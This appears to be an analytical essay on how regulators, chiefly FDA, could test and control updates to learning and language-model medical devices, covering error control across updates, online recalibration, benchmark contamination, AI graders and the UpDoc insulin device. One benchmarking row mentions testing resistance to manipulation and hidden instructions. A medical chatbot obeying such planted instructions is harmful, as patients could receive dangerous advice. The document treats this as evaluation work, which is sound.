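No regulator appears to require manufacturers to limit the chance of error over a series of updates. For change control plans, FDA recommends tests and acceptance criteria for each modification separately. The comparison with the original version gives some protection against bio-creep, and the impact assessment covers the changes together. However, FDA does not ask for an overall error rate in the main text of the guidance. A manufacturer could therefore test 20 updates at 2.5% each without correction and still follow these recommendations.

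FDA is stricter about multiple testing within a single study than across updates. In its guidance on reader studies, the agency says a manufacturer making several performance claims needs a prespecified statistical adjustment for testing multiple subsets of patients. The same reasoning applies to several updates. FDA already asks how often a manufacturer expects to update its device, so reviewers know roughly how many tests there will be. They could ask the manufacturer to divide the permitted error among those tests, or to explain why it has not. The agency also knows about the problem. The 2022 paper on test data reuse had six authors, four of whom worked at FDA, although the paper does not represent the agency's official views.

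One argument against requiring error control across updates is that ordinary submissions don't have to meet this requirement either. Feng and colleagues note that FDA in effect resets the error budget with each new clinical trial. This was less of a concern when every new version required a costly study and an FDA review, which discouraged companies from submitting trivial or doubtful changes. Under a change control plan, another attempt may require little more than retraining the model and running it on stored scans.

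In China, an update based on new data counts as major if performance differs significantly from the last registered version, according to guidance discussed in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). Because this baseline stays fixed between registrations, small losses should eventually add up to a major change. However, if "significantly" refers to statistical significance, the rule puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. A small study may fail to detect a real loss, whereas in a non-inferiority test a small study makes it harder for the manufacturer to pass.

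Bio-creep can also occur between products. FDA lets a competitor use a version updated under a plan as its predicate only after that version has been cleared in a later submission. If each new 510(k) device is slightly worse than its predicate, the chain of comparisons works much like Reset, and no single manufacturer's error budget would prevent the decline.

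## Algorithms that keep learning during use

Software that learns continuously may change after every patient without anyone releasing a new version, so the version a study tested may no longer be in use by the time the study ends.

Testers can still assess the learning procedure by replaying old records in date order. The software predicts each patient's outcome before it receives the true result and updates itself, and the testers score those predictions. However, this shows only how the procedure behaved on one sequence of patients, and another hospital's patients would produce a different model.

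### Late outcomes and feedback from treatment

Software can only learn from a patient once somebody knows the right answer. A stroke detector might get a radiologist's reading the same day. With a program like Allix5, which estimates five-year breast cancer risk, nobody would know whether a low estimate was right until five years had passed. If the program learned from what doctors knew after one year, it would count many patients who develop cancer later as healthy.

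Sometimes doctors confirm the diagnosis only for patients whom the device flagged. If they biopsy nobody else, the cancers that the device missed enter its training data as healthy tissue, and it learns to keep missing similar ones.

Treatment prompted by the software's warnings can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose hospital software sends a warning when a patient's risk of deteriorating is 30% or more, and 100 similar patients each have a 40% risk if untreated. The software warns staff about all of them, treatment prevents half of the 40 expected cases, and 20 patients deteriorate. Software that learns from these results will lower its risk estimate to 20% and stop sending warnings for similar patients. Staff then leave the next 100 untreated, and 40 of them deteriorate.

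In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) suggest two ways to learn the risk without the device's influence. A hospital could withhold the prediction for a random subset of patients, or statisticians could estimate what would have happened without the prediction. Withholding a useful warning may harm patients, though, and the estimate is reliable only if the records include whatever else influenced treatment.

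### Approving updates while the patients change

The error-controlled policies for discrete updates assume that the patient population stays the same. Jean Feng's *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* drops that assumption. A developer keeps proposing retrained models, and an automatic policy called L2A ("learning to approve") decides how much to rely on each one. L2A can also abstain, which might mean referring the patient to a doctor. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, δ, on the same scale as the model's prediction errors.

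At each time point, L2A works as follows:

1. The developer adds a new model to the pool, where all the earlier ones remain available.
2. Several approval strategies each decide how much weight to give every model and how often to abstain. The most cautious always abstains, and the boldest moves to the newest model at once. None may use a model whose error might plausibly exceed δ by more than a small margin.
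3. L2A averages the strategies' decisions, giving more influence to those that have done well. The device then abstains for a random share of patients and uses a weighted average of the models for the rest.
4. Results arrive for a new batch of patients. L2A multiplies each strategy's influence by e^(−λ × loss), where λ is a learning rate, and rescales the total to 100%.

For example, if two strategies start with equal influence and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every round, then with a λ of 1.6 the better strategy has 58% of the influence after one round and 83% after five.

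The guarantee is that the expected average loss over the whole period will not exceed δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. It requires a representative batch of patients with known diagnoses at every time point, and a known limit on how much any model's error can rise compared with the recent past. That limit is hard to verify because a hospital might replace its record system overnight.

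Feng tested L2A in four simulations, each with 50 time points and 75 new patients at each. Repeated significance tests worked well in the two simulations with a stable population, but did badly when the population shifted each time a new model was approved. A more defensive method showed the opposite pattern. L2A chose among 12 strategies and matched or beat the best fixed policy in all four simulations. It abstained more when shifts kept making new models worse, and less when the population was stable.

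The guarantee was loose because Feng set δ to the error of the first model and ε to 60% of δ. The average loss could have been 60% above the original model's starting level without breaking the bound.

She also replayed ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. The locked model's error rose from 0.08 to 0.10. L2A kept the average error at about 0.08, while accepting every update without testing gave 0.075. The records may understate real drift, because the hospital had randomly shifted the dates to protect privacy. Feng therefore added a dataset of Yelp reviews with exact dates, where the task was to predict star ratings. The locked model got steadily worse, and L2A did almost as well as the best fixed policy, but the Yelp result is weak evidence about medicine.

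L2A's protection depends on abstaining for some patients. It picks these patients at random, so it does not specifically send the hardest cases to a doctor. A device meant to work without a specialist may also have nobody to refer patients to.

### Recalibrating a risk score

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues take a more limited approach, in which the original model stays fixed and only a simple correction to its output changes. If z is the original risk expressed as log odds, the corrected risk is:

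risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Setting a to 0 and b to 1 reproduces the original score. The method, Bayesian logistic revision (BLR), starts with a probability distribution over a and b, centred on those values. It predicts each patient's risk by averaging over that distribution. Once the outcome is known, BLR gives more weight to the values of a and b that predicted it better. A variant, MarBLR, allows for changes over time in the right correction, so it adapts faster but is more sensitive to chance variation.

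Suppose a score gives a group of patients a 20% risk, but better care has cut the true rate to 10%. Assume also that only the intercept, a, can change, and that its starting distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10 of the first 100 patients become ill, Bayesian logistic regression (BLR) lowers the estimate to about 12%, not all the way to 10%, because the starting distribution limits the influence of a small sample. After 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the estimate is 10.3%.

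The guarantee concerns log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the software gave to what actually happened. A 20% estimate has a loss of 0.22 if the patient stays well and 1.61 if the patient becomes ill. For this one-number correction, the theorem limits the average extra loss over T patients, compared with the locked score, to:

ln(1 + Tσ²/4) ÷ 2T

Here σ is the starting standard deviation. The limit is 0.0099 over 100 patients and 0.0021 over 1,000. If the original 20% were still correct, its average loss would be 0.50, so learning could raise the loss by at most 2% over 100 patients and 0.4% over 1,000. In return, learning protects against the much larger loss from a locked score that has become wrong. In the example, where the true rate has fallen to 10%, that avoidable loss is 0.037 per patient, about 18 times the limit over 1,000 patients.

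The bound holds however the patients change. But it only measures the device's performance relative to the locked score, so it still holds if both become poor. L2A bounds the error itself, which requires stronger assumptions.

The team replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They set the bound at 5% of the locked model's initial loss. The last three rows of the table involve a second model, which the team refitted on all past data every 270 admissions:

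| Method | Average calibration error (0 is perfect) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Locked original | 1.526 | 0.904 |
| Recalibrated with BLR | 0.693 | 0.906 |
| Recalibrated with MarBLR | 0.450 | 0.907 |
| Original and refitted models combined by BLR | 0.429 | 0.924 |
| Original and refitted models combined by MarBLR | 0.482 | 0.925 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.657 | 0.924 |

Recalibration corrected the size of the risk estimates but barely changed how well the model ranked patients. Improving the ranking required refitting the model. Combining the refitted model with the original gave about the same AUC as the refitted model alone, with better calibration and a guarantee that refitting alone does not provide.

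The bound loosens roughly in proportion to the number of values the software can adjust, so it would be of little use for a neural network that changed millions of weights.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

An algorithm that performs well on average can still perform badly for a time. Suppose the true risk is still 20%, but by chance 8 of the first 20 patients become ill, which happens about 3% of the time. BLR would raise its estimate to about 30%, and its predictions for the next patients would be worse than the locked score's. When Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated a refitted model that suddenly deteriorated, every online method they tested got worse before it recovered.

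An improvement in average performance can also hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose the locked score gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk, but the true risk has fallen to 10% for 800 of them and is still 20% for the other 200. Bayesian logistic regression (BLR) will move everyone's predicted risk to about 12%. Average log loss improves by about 0.023, but the software now understates the risk for the 200 patients whose risk the locked score had right. If the hospital treats patients with a predicted risk above 15%, it will treat none of those 200, although about 40 of them will become ill.

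A manufacturer could run a separate correction for each group, and the guarantee would apply within each. For a group of only 200 patients, though, the limit on extra loss is 0.0065, three times the limit for 1,000. The manufacturer would also have to know in advance which groups matter. In the team's simulation with two groups, predictions for both were better calibrated than under the locked model. Letting the correction differ between the groups improved calibration for the smaller one but made it slightly worse for the larger one.

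Log loss does not measure sensitivity or specificity at the threshold that a clinic uses, so the bound does not guarantee a minimum for either. The bound also does not solve the feedback problem. In the deterioration example, BLR could satisfy the bound by accurately predicting what happens after treatment, which is not what staff need to know when deciding whom to treat. The COPD and intensive-care studies could not test for this because they replayed old records of patients whose care no learning device had influenced.

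### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have focused on whether a model can learn from new data without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what it learned earlier. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a hospital study in which retraining a model when drift was detected maintained its performance. In another study of four cancer datasets, a method designed to retain earlier learning preserved calibration and discrimination better than ordinary retraining did.

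*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes three measurements for tracking a model through successive updates, because a model that adapts easily to new data may also forget easily. The measurements are for models updated in distinct steps, and the paper treats models that learn from every case as a separate category.

A single summary figure, such as accuracy, can hide differences in sensitivity and specificity. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) tested a system in which a language model writes explicit decision rules. The researchers built rules from 1,000 intensive-care cases, then replaced one clinical score among the inputs with another and adapted the rules using 40 new cases. Compared with rules built from those 40 cases alone, the adapted rules had higher sensitivity (89.1% against 81.2%) and lower specificity (28.7% against 37.0%), but accuracy was almost identical, at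 about 59%.

The evidence for large imaging models is even thinner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) found that it comes mostly from benchmark tasks presented in sequence, rather than from clinics changing over time. Models retained earlier skills in some of these tests, but the tests did not show whether calibration or sensitivity in subgroups would hold steady under real drift. The review concludes that the evidence does not yet favour any particular trigger or method for updating models.

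### FDA's position and the devices on the market

FDA staff said in the 2025 webinar that the guidance on change control plans applies "in general" to continuously learning devices, and they urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them. The guidance leaves it to manufacturers to propose the "boundaries or guardrails" on automatic changes.

For the 20% risk score, a guardrail might keep the odds between half and double their original value, which would keep the estimate between 11% and 33%. If the true rate fell to 10%, the software would typically reach the lower limit after about 250 patients, and staff could then investigate.

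The FDA's recommendations on testing and labelling are poorly suited to software that learns continuously. If the software changes after every patient, it would need automatic tests and a constant supply of new cases with known diagnoses, and any performance figure in its labelling would soon be out of date.

FDA is not known to have authorised any device that retrains itself in use. Feng wrote in December 2020 that there were none, and FDA had still not authorised an unlocked model by November 2024. The best evidence for 2026 is *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, which describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorisation. That wording allows for exceptions, and one could have gone unnoticed because public summaries of change control plans often lack detail.

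### Continuous learning or frequent releases

The main argument for permitting these devices is that a locked algorithm is not safe either, because its accuracy can decline as patients and practice change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on European law, adds that the paperwork and cost of getting changes assessed often lead manufacturers to sell static models. A device that keeps learning could correct errors sooner and adapt to each hospital, although a small hospital would supply few cases to learn from.

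But most of these benefits do not require the software to change after every patient. A manufacturer could retrain a model every month or quarter, test the result and then release it. As with Fibresolve, it could compare two fixed versions on the same patients before any hospital used the new one. Discrete releases also let staff look for treatment feedback, check subgroups and restore an earlier version whose performance they know.

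Continuous learning is easiest to justify for a correction with one or two adjustable numbers, when outcomes arrive quickly, treatment seldom changes those outcomes, and the software cannot move outside set limits. BLR comes close to meeting these conditions, and its possible harm is at least partly quantifiable. No comparable guarantee exists for software that rewrites a whole neural network during use, so discrete releases are safer.

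## Testing a device built on a general-purpose model

A device built on a language model is hard to test even if nobody updates it. IDx-DR reads retinal photographs and has only a few possible results, so its trial could count the correct ones. But patients can type anything, in any order, to a chatbot that tells them whether their symptoms need urgent care, and the chatbot can reply in countless ways.

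*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's view that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing on a representative sample. But size can't be the whole problem, since nobody could test IDx-DR on every possible photograph either, and a random sample can represent a population of any size.

A bigger difficulty is that the manufacturer has no population of user inputs to sample from. Before launch, nobody knows what users will type, and redesigning the screen may change it. Stored conversations help less than stored scans because they contain a patient's answers to questions the device didn't ask. Replies are also harder to score, because two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a single reply can combine the right diagnosis with a dangerous dose.

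### The two axes of risk

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests scaling the evidence to a device's position on two axes. The first is what the software does. At the lowest level, it provides information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, without recommending anything. At successively higher levels, it provides information that directs somebody to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, and acts fully autonomously. The second axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

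In some of FDA's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would also look at how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the risk of an output may depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, or a generalist or a specialist.

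Covington points out that FDA does not say how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected in its comments to FDA that the line between non-directive and action-directing information is not obvious. For example, "your risk of a heart attack is 20%" seems non-directive, but it is less clear how to classify "people with your risk usually see a doctor this week". The Chamber asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warned that if a small difference in placement made a large difference in cost, manufacturers might design devices to fit the boundaries instead of to address the risks.

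### The ten benchmarking elements

FDA suggests that premarket evaluation have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the device through large, reusable sets of test questions or simulated conversations, without involving patients. The manufacturer would choose from ten elements according to the device's intended use and risk:

| Element | What the tests would examine |
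|---|---|
| Safety: recognising danger | How soon the device escalates as symptoms develop; needless referrals count as errors as well as missed emergencies |
| Safety: staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, hidden instructions and gradual drift off topic, without refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety: uncertainty | Whether it defers to a clinician when it should, and avoids false confidence about contested or outdated information |
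| Proficiency: clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special populations |
| Proficiency: gathering information | Follow-up questions, a complete list of possible diagnoses, and not settling on one too early |
| Proficiency: calculation | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Proficiency: communication | Suitability for the user's health literacy, empathy, and avoiding coercion or over-reliance |
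| Generalisability: robustness | Consistency over repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered information and long conversations |
| Generalisability: subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Agentic skills | Planning within safe limits, noticing errors made by tools, and getting human approval before irreversible steps |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which carry out tasks in several steps or use other software. FDA would expect manufacturers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, base their scoring rubrics on guidelines or have experts validate them, and use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

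According to FDA wording quoted by Innolitics, the device under test would be "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". A foundation model's benchmark scores would therefore not be enough. A model tested alone may give the correct dose for a patient with kidney disease, but the device could still give the wrong one if its retrieval step supplied an outdated guideline. Guardrails can also make a device safer than the model alone. Testing the deployed configuration captures both effects, but the results apply only to that configuration.

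### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark result is unreliable if the foundation model learned the answers during training. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text that may include public test questions, and a device manufacturer usually cannot search that text. Suppose 30% of the questions in a test had leaked, and the device answers all of those correctly but only 80% of the others. It would score 86%, six points above its accuracy on new questions.

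Innolitics reports that FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as weaknesses of public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every device scores close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish them.

FDA's aim of using public tests makes contamination harder to prevent. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency uses "benchmarking" to mean tests that are "well-defined, published, and reusable", although it would also consider tests that manufacturers develop for their own devices. A shared public test would let reviewers compare products, but once it is published, its questions can easily enter the next model's training data. FDA therefore asks whether qualified third parties could keep test sets from developers. This is difficult even for third parties when a model runs on its developer's servers, because every test sends the questions there. The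 testers would need the developer to agree not to store the questions or train on them, and would still have to replace some of the questions regularly.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results with real users

An uncontaminated benchmark can still mislead if people use the device differently from the testers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. They gave participants written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and what the patient should do.

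When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and some did not act on a correct suggestion. Neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

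The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill themselves, and the models are now old. Newer models may generate better questions, but a benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts at the start would not show whether they do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, reported a more favourable result from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The study compared clinicians with and without access to AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks for possible errors during a visit, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Part of the gain could reflect better note-taking, since the reviewers worked from records. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research.

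GPT-4o was therefore of little use to the public in one study and apparently useful to clinicians in the other. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison. In Nairobi the software worked from a trained clinician's notes, whereas members of the public had to decide what to mention. Still, the results support FDA's position that a foundation model's scores are weak evidence about a particular device.

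### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Clinical confirmation is meant to find problems that benchmarks miss. FDA describes five approaches, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. The limitations in the last column follow from the designs and do not come from FDA:

| Approach | How it works | Main limitation for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from real past patients, with synthetic data added where real data are scarce | Past patients cannot answer its questions |
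| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but staff do not see its outputs | It cannot talk to the patient or influence anyone |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | Actors know which details matter and may describe them too clearly |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from it | Clinicians may disagree, or prefer fluent answers |
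| Prospective study | Patients or clinicians use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Slow and expensive, and usually too small to detect rare harms |

Not every device would need a prospective study. In the FDA Law Blog article *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers the five methods reasonable and notes that all have precedents with other types of device. The Chamber asks FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be sufficient. Shadow deployment seems well suited to software that summarises records, because the software can complete its task without anyone reading the result. For a chatbot that questions patients, testing with actors playing patients would usually be more informative.

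Manufacturers also need a benchmark for open-ended answers. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two of FDA's suggestions, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose that, by the panel's standard, the chatbot gives acceptable advice in 85% of cases and a typical clinician does so in 80%. The chatbot does better than the typical clinician but still departs from the panel's standard in 15% of cases.

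As in a reader study, the manufacturer needs a good sample of both clinicians and cases to estimate how a median clinician performs. It must also decide whether to sample generalists or specialists. Wilson Sonsini reports that FDA is considering a third kind of comparison, with the care patients would probably get without the device. That care might be a delayed specialist appointment or nothing at all, so this comparison could justify a less accurate device where doctors are scarce. The unit of analysis could also be a clinician working with the device.

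FDA has not said how large any of these studies should be. It concedes that they "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks the public how to choose endpoints and sample sizes. Lenz regards sample size and statistical analysis as the main challenge. Ordinary statistical methods can partly answer these questions.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

Suppose the most serious error the chatbot could make is to tell someone with stroke symptoms to wait until morning. If it does this with probability p in each test, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent tests is:

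(1 − p)ⁿ

If a device fails each test independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So after 300 tests without a failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 37,000 with the stricter one-sided error of 2.5% used for the studies above.

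A plan that allows some failures requires more tests. For the same 95% bound, the manufacturer needs about 47,400 tests if it permits one failure and about 63,000 if it permits two. It has to decide how many failures to permit before testing starts.

A good device can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean up to 100 such errors in every million stroke conversations.

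The bound also applies only to the kinds of input that the testers sampled. If one user in 1,000 describes symptoms in a mixture of two languages, and the device always fails on those messages, the real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the supposed limit. If the test contains no such messages, running more tests of the same kind would never reveal the problem. Searching deliberately for dangerous inputs is a good way to find faults, but the share of failures in such a search does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

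### Repeated runs are not new cases

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a device that gives wrong advice in 10% of tests might have a 10% chance of error on every case, or it might always be wrong on the same 10% of cases. Running each case twice would help to distinguish these possibilities. About 1% of cases would go wrong both times under the first, and 10% under the second.

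Most devices will probably be somewhere in between. The variance of the measured error rate, for n cases with r runs each, is:

B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × r)

B is the variation between cases and W is the variation between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes an error rate of 10%, with half of the total variance coming from each source:

| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error |
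|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, one run each | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 cases, ten runs each | 2,000 | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 cases, one run each | 2,000 | 0.7 points |

With 200 cases, the standard error would not fall below 1.5 points no matter how many times each case was run. An analyst who treated the 2,000 answers in the second design as independent would report 0.7 points, less than half the correct figure. The mistake can be far worse when failures are rare. If a manufacturer writes 300 stroke scenarios and runs each one 100 times without a failure, it has 30,000 correct results but has sampled only 300 situations. It therefore cannot rule out that the device always fails in nearly 1% of the situations it might encounter.

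Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency, especially if patients will use a device often. If a device has a 1% chance of giving bad advice each time it is asked about a particular situation, ten test runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A patient who asks about that situation once a day for 100 days has a 63% chance of getting bad advice at least once.

Turning off the random choice of words makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Some cases that used to fail occasionally may then fail every time.

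### Correcting the mistakes of an AI grader

Few manufacturers could pay physicians to read and grade 30,000 conversations. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) classifies evaluation methods as benchmarking, human evaluation and model-based evaluation, and discusses the trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. In model-based evaluation, a second AI system can grade the answers. FDA seems open to this. It writes that its requirements for independent graders "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", as quoted by Innolitics.

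A grader is itself a diagnostic test for bad answers, with its own sensitivity and specificity. The share it flags is therefore not the true error rate, which is:

(share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI grader flags 4% of 10,000 answers:

| Grader | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
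| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 98% | 205 | 195 | 51 | 2.6% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99.5% | 354 | 46 | 354 | 7.1% |

The same 4% can therefore mean that the device is much better or much worse than it looks. If the acceptance criterion were an error rate below 5%, only the first device would meet it.

The manufacturer has to estimate the grader's accuracy by comparing its grades with those of human experts. Innolitics suggests that people could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a language model trained on those could grade the rest. If 2.6% of the reports contain errors, only about 26 of the 1,000 would have one. A grader that caught 21 of these would have an estimated sensitivity of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 93%.

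The grader's specificity matters even more when errors are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged 19 of the 974 good reports, its true rate of false flags could be between about 1.2% and 3.0%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the device's error rate could be between 1.3% and 3.6%.

It would be more efficient for the experts to read all 400 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the 9,600 that the grader passed. In the first example, they would find 205 errors among the flagged answers and about five in the random sample. The estimated error rate would again be about 2.5%, but with an interval of roughly 2.2% to 3.2%. This method doesn't rely on an assumed sensitivity or specificity, although it assumes that the experts are right.

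Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader. Innolitics proposed auditing its AI grader against acceptance rates above 95% and having a second model check the grader. If only 2.6% of answers are bad, a grader that approved everything would agree with perfect experts 97.4% of the time. A second model may not help much if both models tend to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, a grader built on the device's own foundation model is likely to miss some of the device's errors, and measuring the grader's accuracy on another device's answers would not reveal this.

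### UpDoc: a conversation around fixed rules

A manufacturer can avoid much of this testing by limiting what the language model does. UpDoc, which FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281), helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 its maker called it the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models.

According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a healthcare provider enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rules for changing the dose and the safety instructions. Patients then report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use by typing, speaking or chatting, with a "Conversation Service" handling the chat. The software calculates each new dose from the provider's plan.

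The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, gives more detail about the rules. No adjustment may exceed 20% unless the provider decides otherwise. Doses can rise only every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, but can fall daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the provider. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

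Neither document mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* relies partly on a patent to reconstruct the design. The patent describes configuring a language model to pursue an agenda and collect specific information, while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. On this reading, the model collects the data and communicates with the patient, and fixed rules determine the medical decision. Public information is so limited that MedTech Dive could report in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

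The company did no clinical testing. It relied on a comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a chat function, and on software, cybersecurity and usability tests. FDA concluded from the usability studies that patients and providers could perform the critical tasks safely, but its summary doesn't report the number of participants or the error rates.

Fixed rules can be tested exhaustively, or nearly so, because each combination of plan and readings has one correct dose. Errors in the conversation can still cause harm. Suppose a patient on 20 units says a reading was 118, and the software records 180. If this raises the average above the target, the rules will correctly calculate an increase that the patient does not need, although the default limit would cap the new dose at 24 units. The software could also calculate the right dose but state it wrongly in the chat.

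Both errors can be checked against a definite right answer, so a conventional test can measure how often they occur. For example, if 3,000 spoken readings from 3,000 different people were all recorded correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Symptoms are harder to test, because the lock works only if the software recognises that "I've felt a bit strange since lunch" describes a symptom, and people could say that in countless ways.

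### Objections to the competency approach

FDA compares its proposal to the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners do not test a doctor on every possible situation, so perhaps regulators need not test a device on every one either. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

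The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks within the intended use, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when to escalate, together with a statement of where the device is unreliable. Part of this disagreement is about wording, because FDA would also select its elements by intended use, and two of them are gathering information and recognising danger.

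But the objection is right about one weakness in the analogy. A licensing exam can sample a small part of medicine because a person who answers difficult questions correctly can usually handle easier, related ones. Nobody has established that this holds for language models, which can solve a hard case and then fail when somebody rewords it. In the Bean study, models that did very well on the written scenarios did not help people who had to describe the same scenarios themselves. Until there is better evidence that one skill predicts another, a manufacturer should test each task it claims the device can perform.

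In ordinary device development, acceptance criteria come from design inputs, the written requirements that the product must meet. Lenz notes that FDA discusses how to assess a generative device but not how to write these requirements for a product whose outputs vary, a question she says should arguably come first. She also suggests that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification (checking that a device meets its requirements) and validation (checking that it serves its users' needs).

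FDA's suggestions about rubrics and comparators only partly answer this. A rubric based on guidelines can define a good answer, and a median clinician can provide a minimum standard, but neither establishes how often a dangerous answer is acceptable. The question mostly doesn't arise for UpDoc's dosing, because the provider's plan is an exact requirement. The manufacturer of the urgent-care chatbot would have to write its own requirement. One might be that the device recommends emergency care for any of a list of stroke symptoms, however the patient words them, and fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. Testers would then know which situations to sample and that they need about 3,000 independent ones without a failure. The company would also have to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000 to FDA before testing began.

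## Handling changes to prompts, retrieval and the vendor's model

The maker of an urgent-care chatbot could change the chatbot's advice in a minute, without retraining, by editing one sentence of its instructions. FDA wrote its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) mainly with retraining in mind, and it is not obvious how the guidance applies to such an edit.

The general legal tests for a new submission still apply, so whether the edit requires one depends on how far it could affect safety, effectiveness or intended use, not on how many words it changes.

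### What can change without retraining

The table covers six parts of the chatbot's deployed configuration. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA also mentions changes to orchestration logic, the code that decides which step comes next. The system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The sampling settings control how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

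| Part, and who changes it | Possible effect on care | Documentation may be enough | A PCCP might cover | New submission likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: manufacturer | "Keep replies short" removes a warning | Correcting the company's address | Rewording questions within set limits | Telling the chatbot to name a diagnosis |
| Sampling settings: manufacturer, or supplier if defaults change | Advice varies more between identical patients | Raising a length limit that replies never reach | Choosing a value from a tested range | An untested value that could noticeably change the advice |
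| Retrieved documents: manufacturer, hospital or guideline publisher | An outdated guideline leads to a wrong dose | Replacing a file with an identical copy | Scheduled updates from named publishers | Adding guidelines for a condition outside the authorised use |
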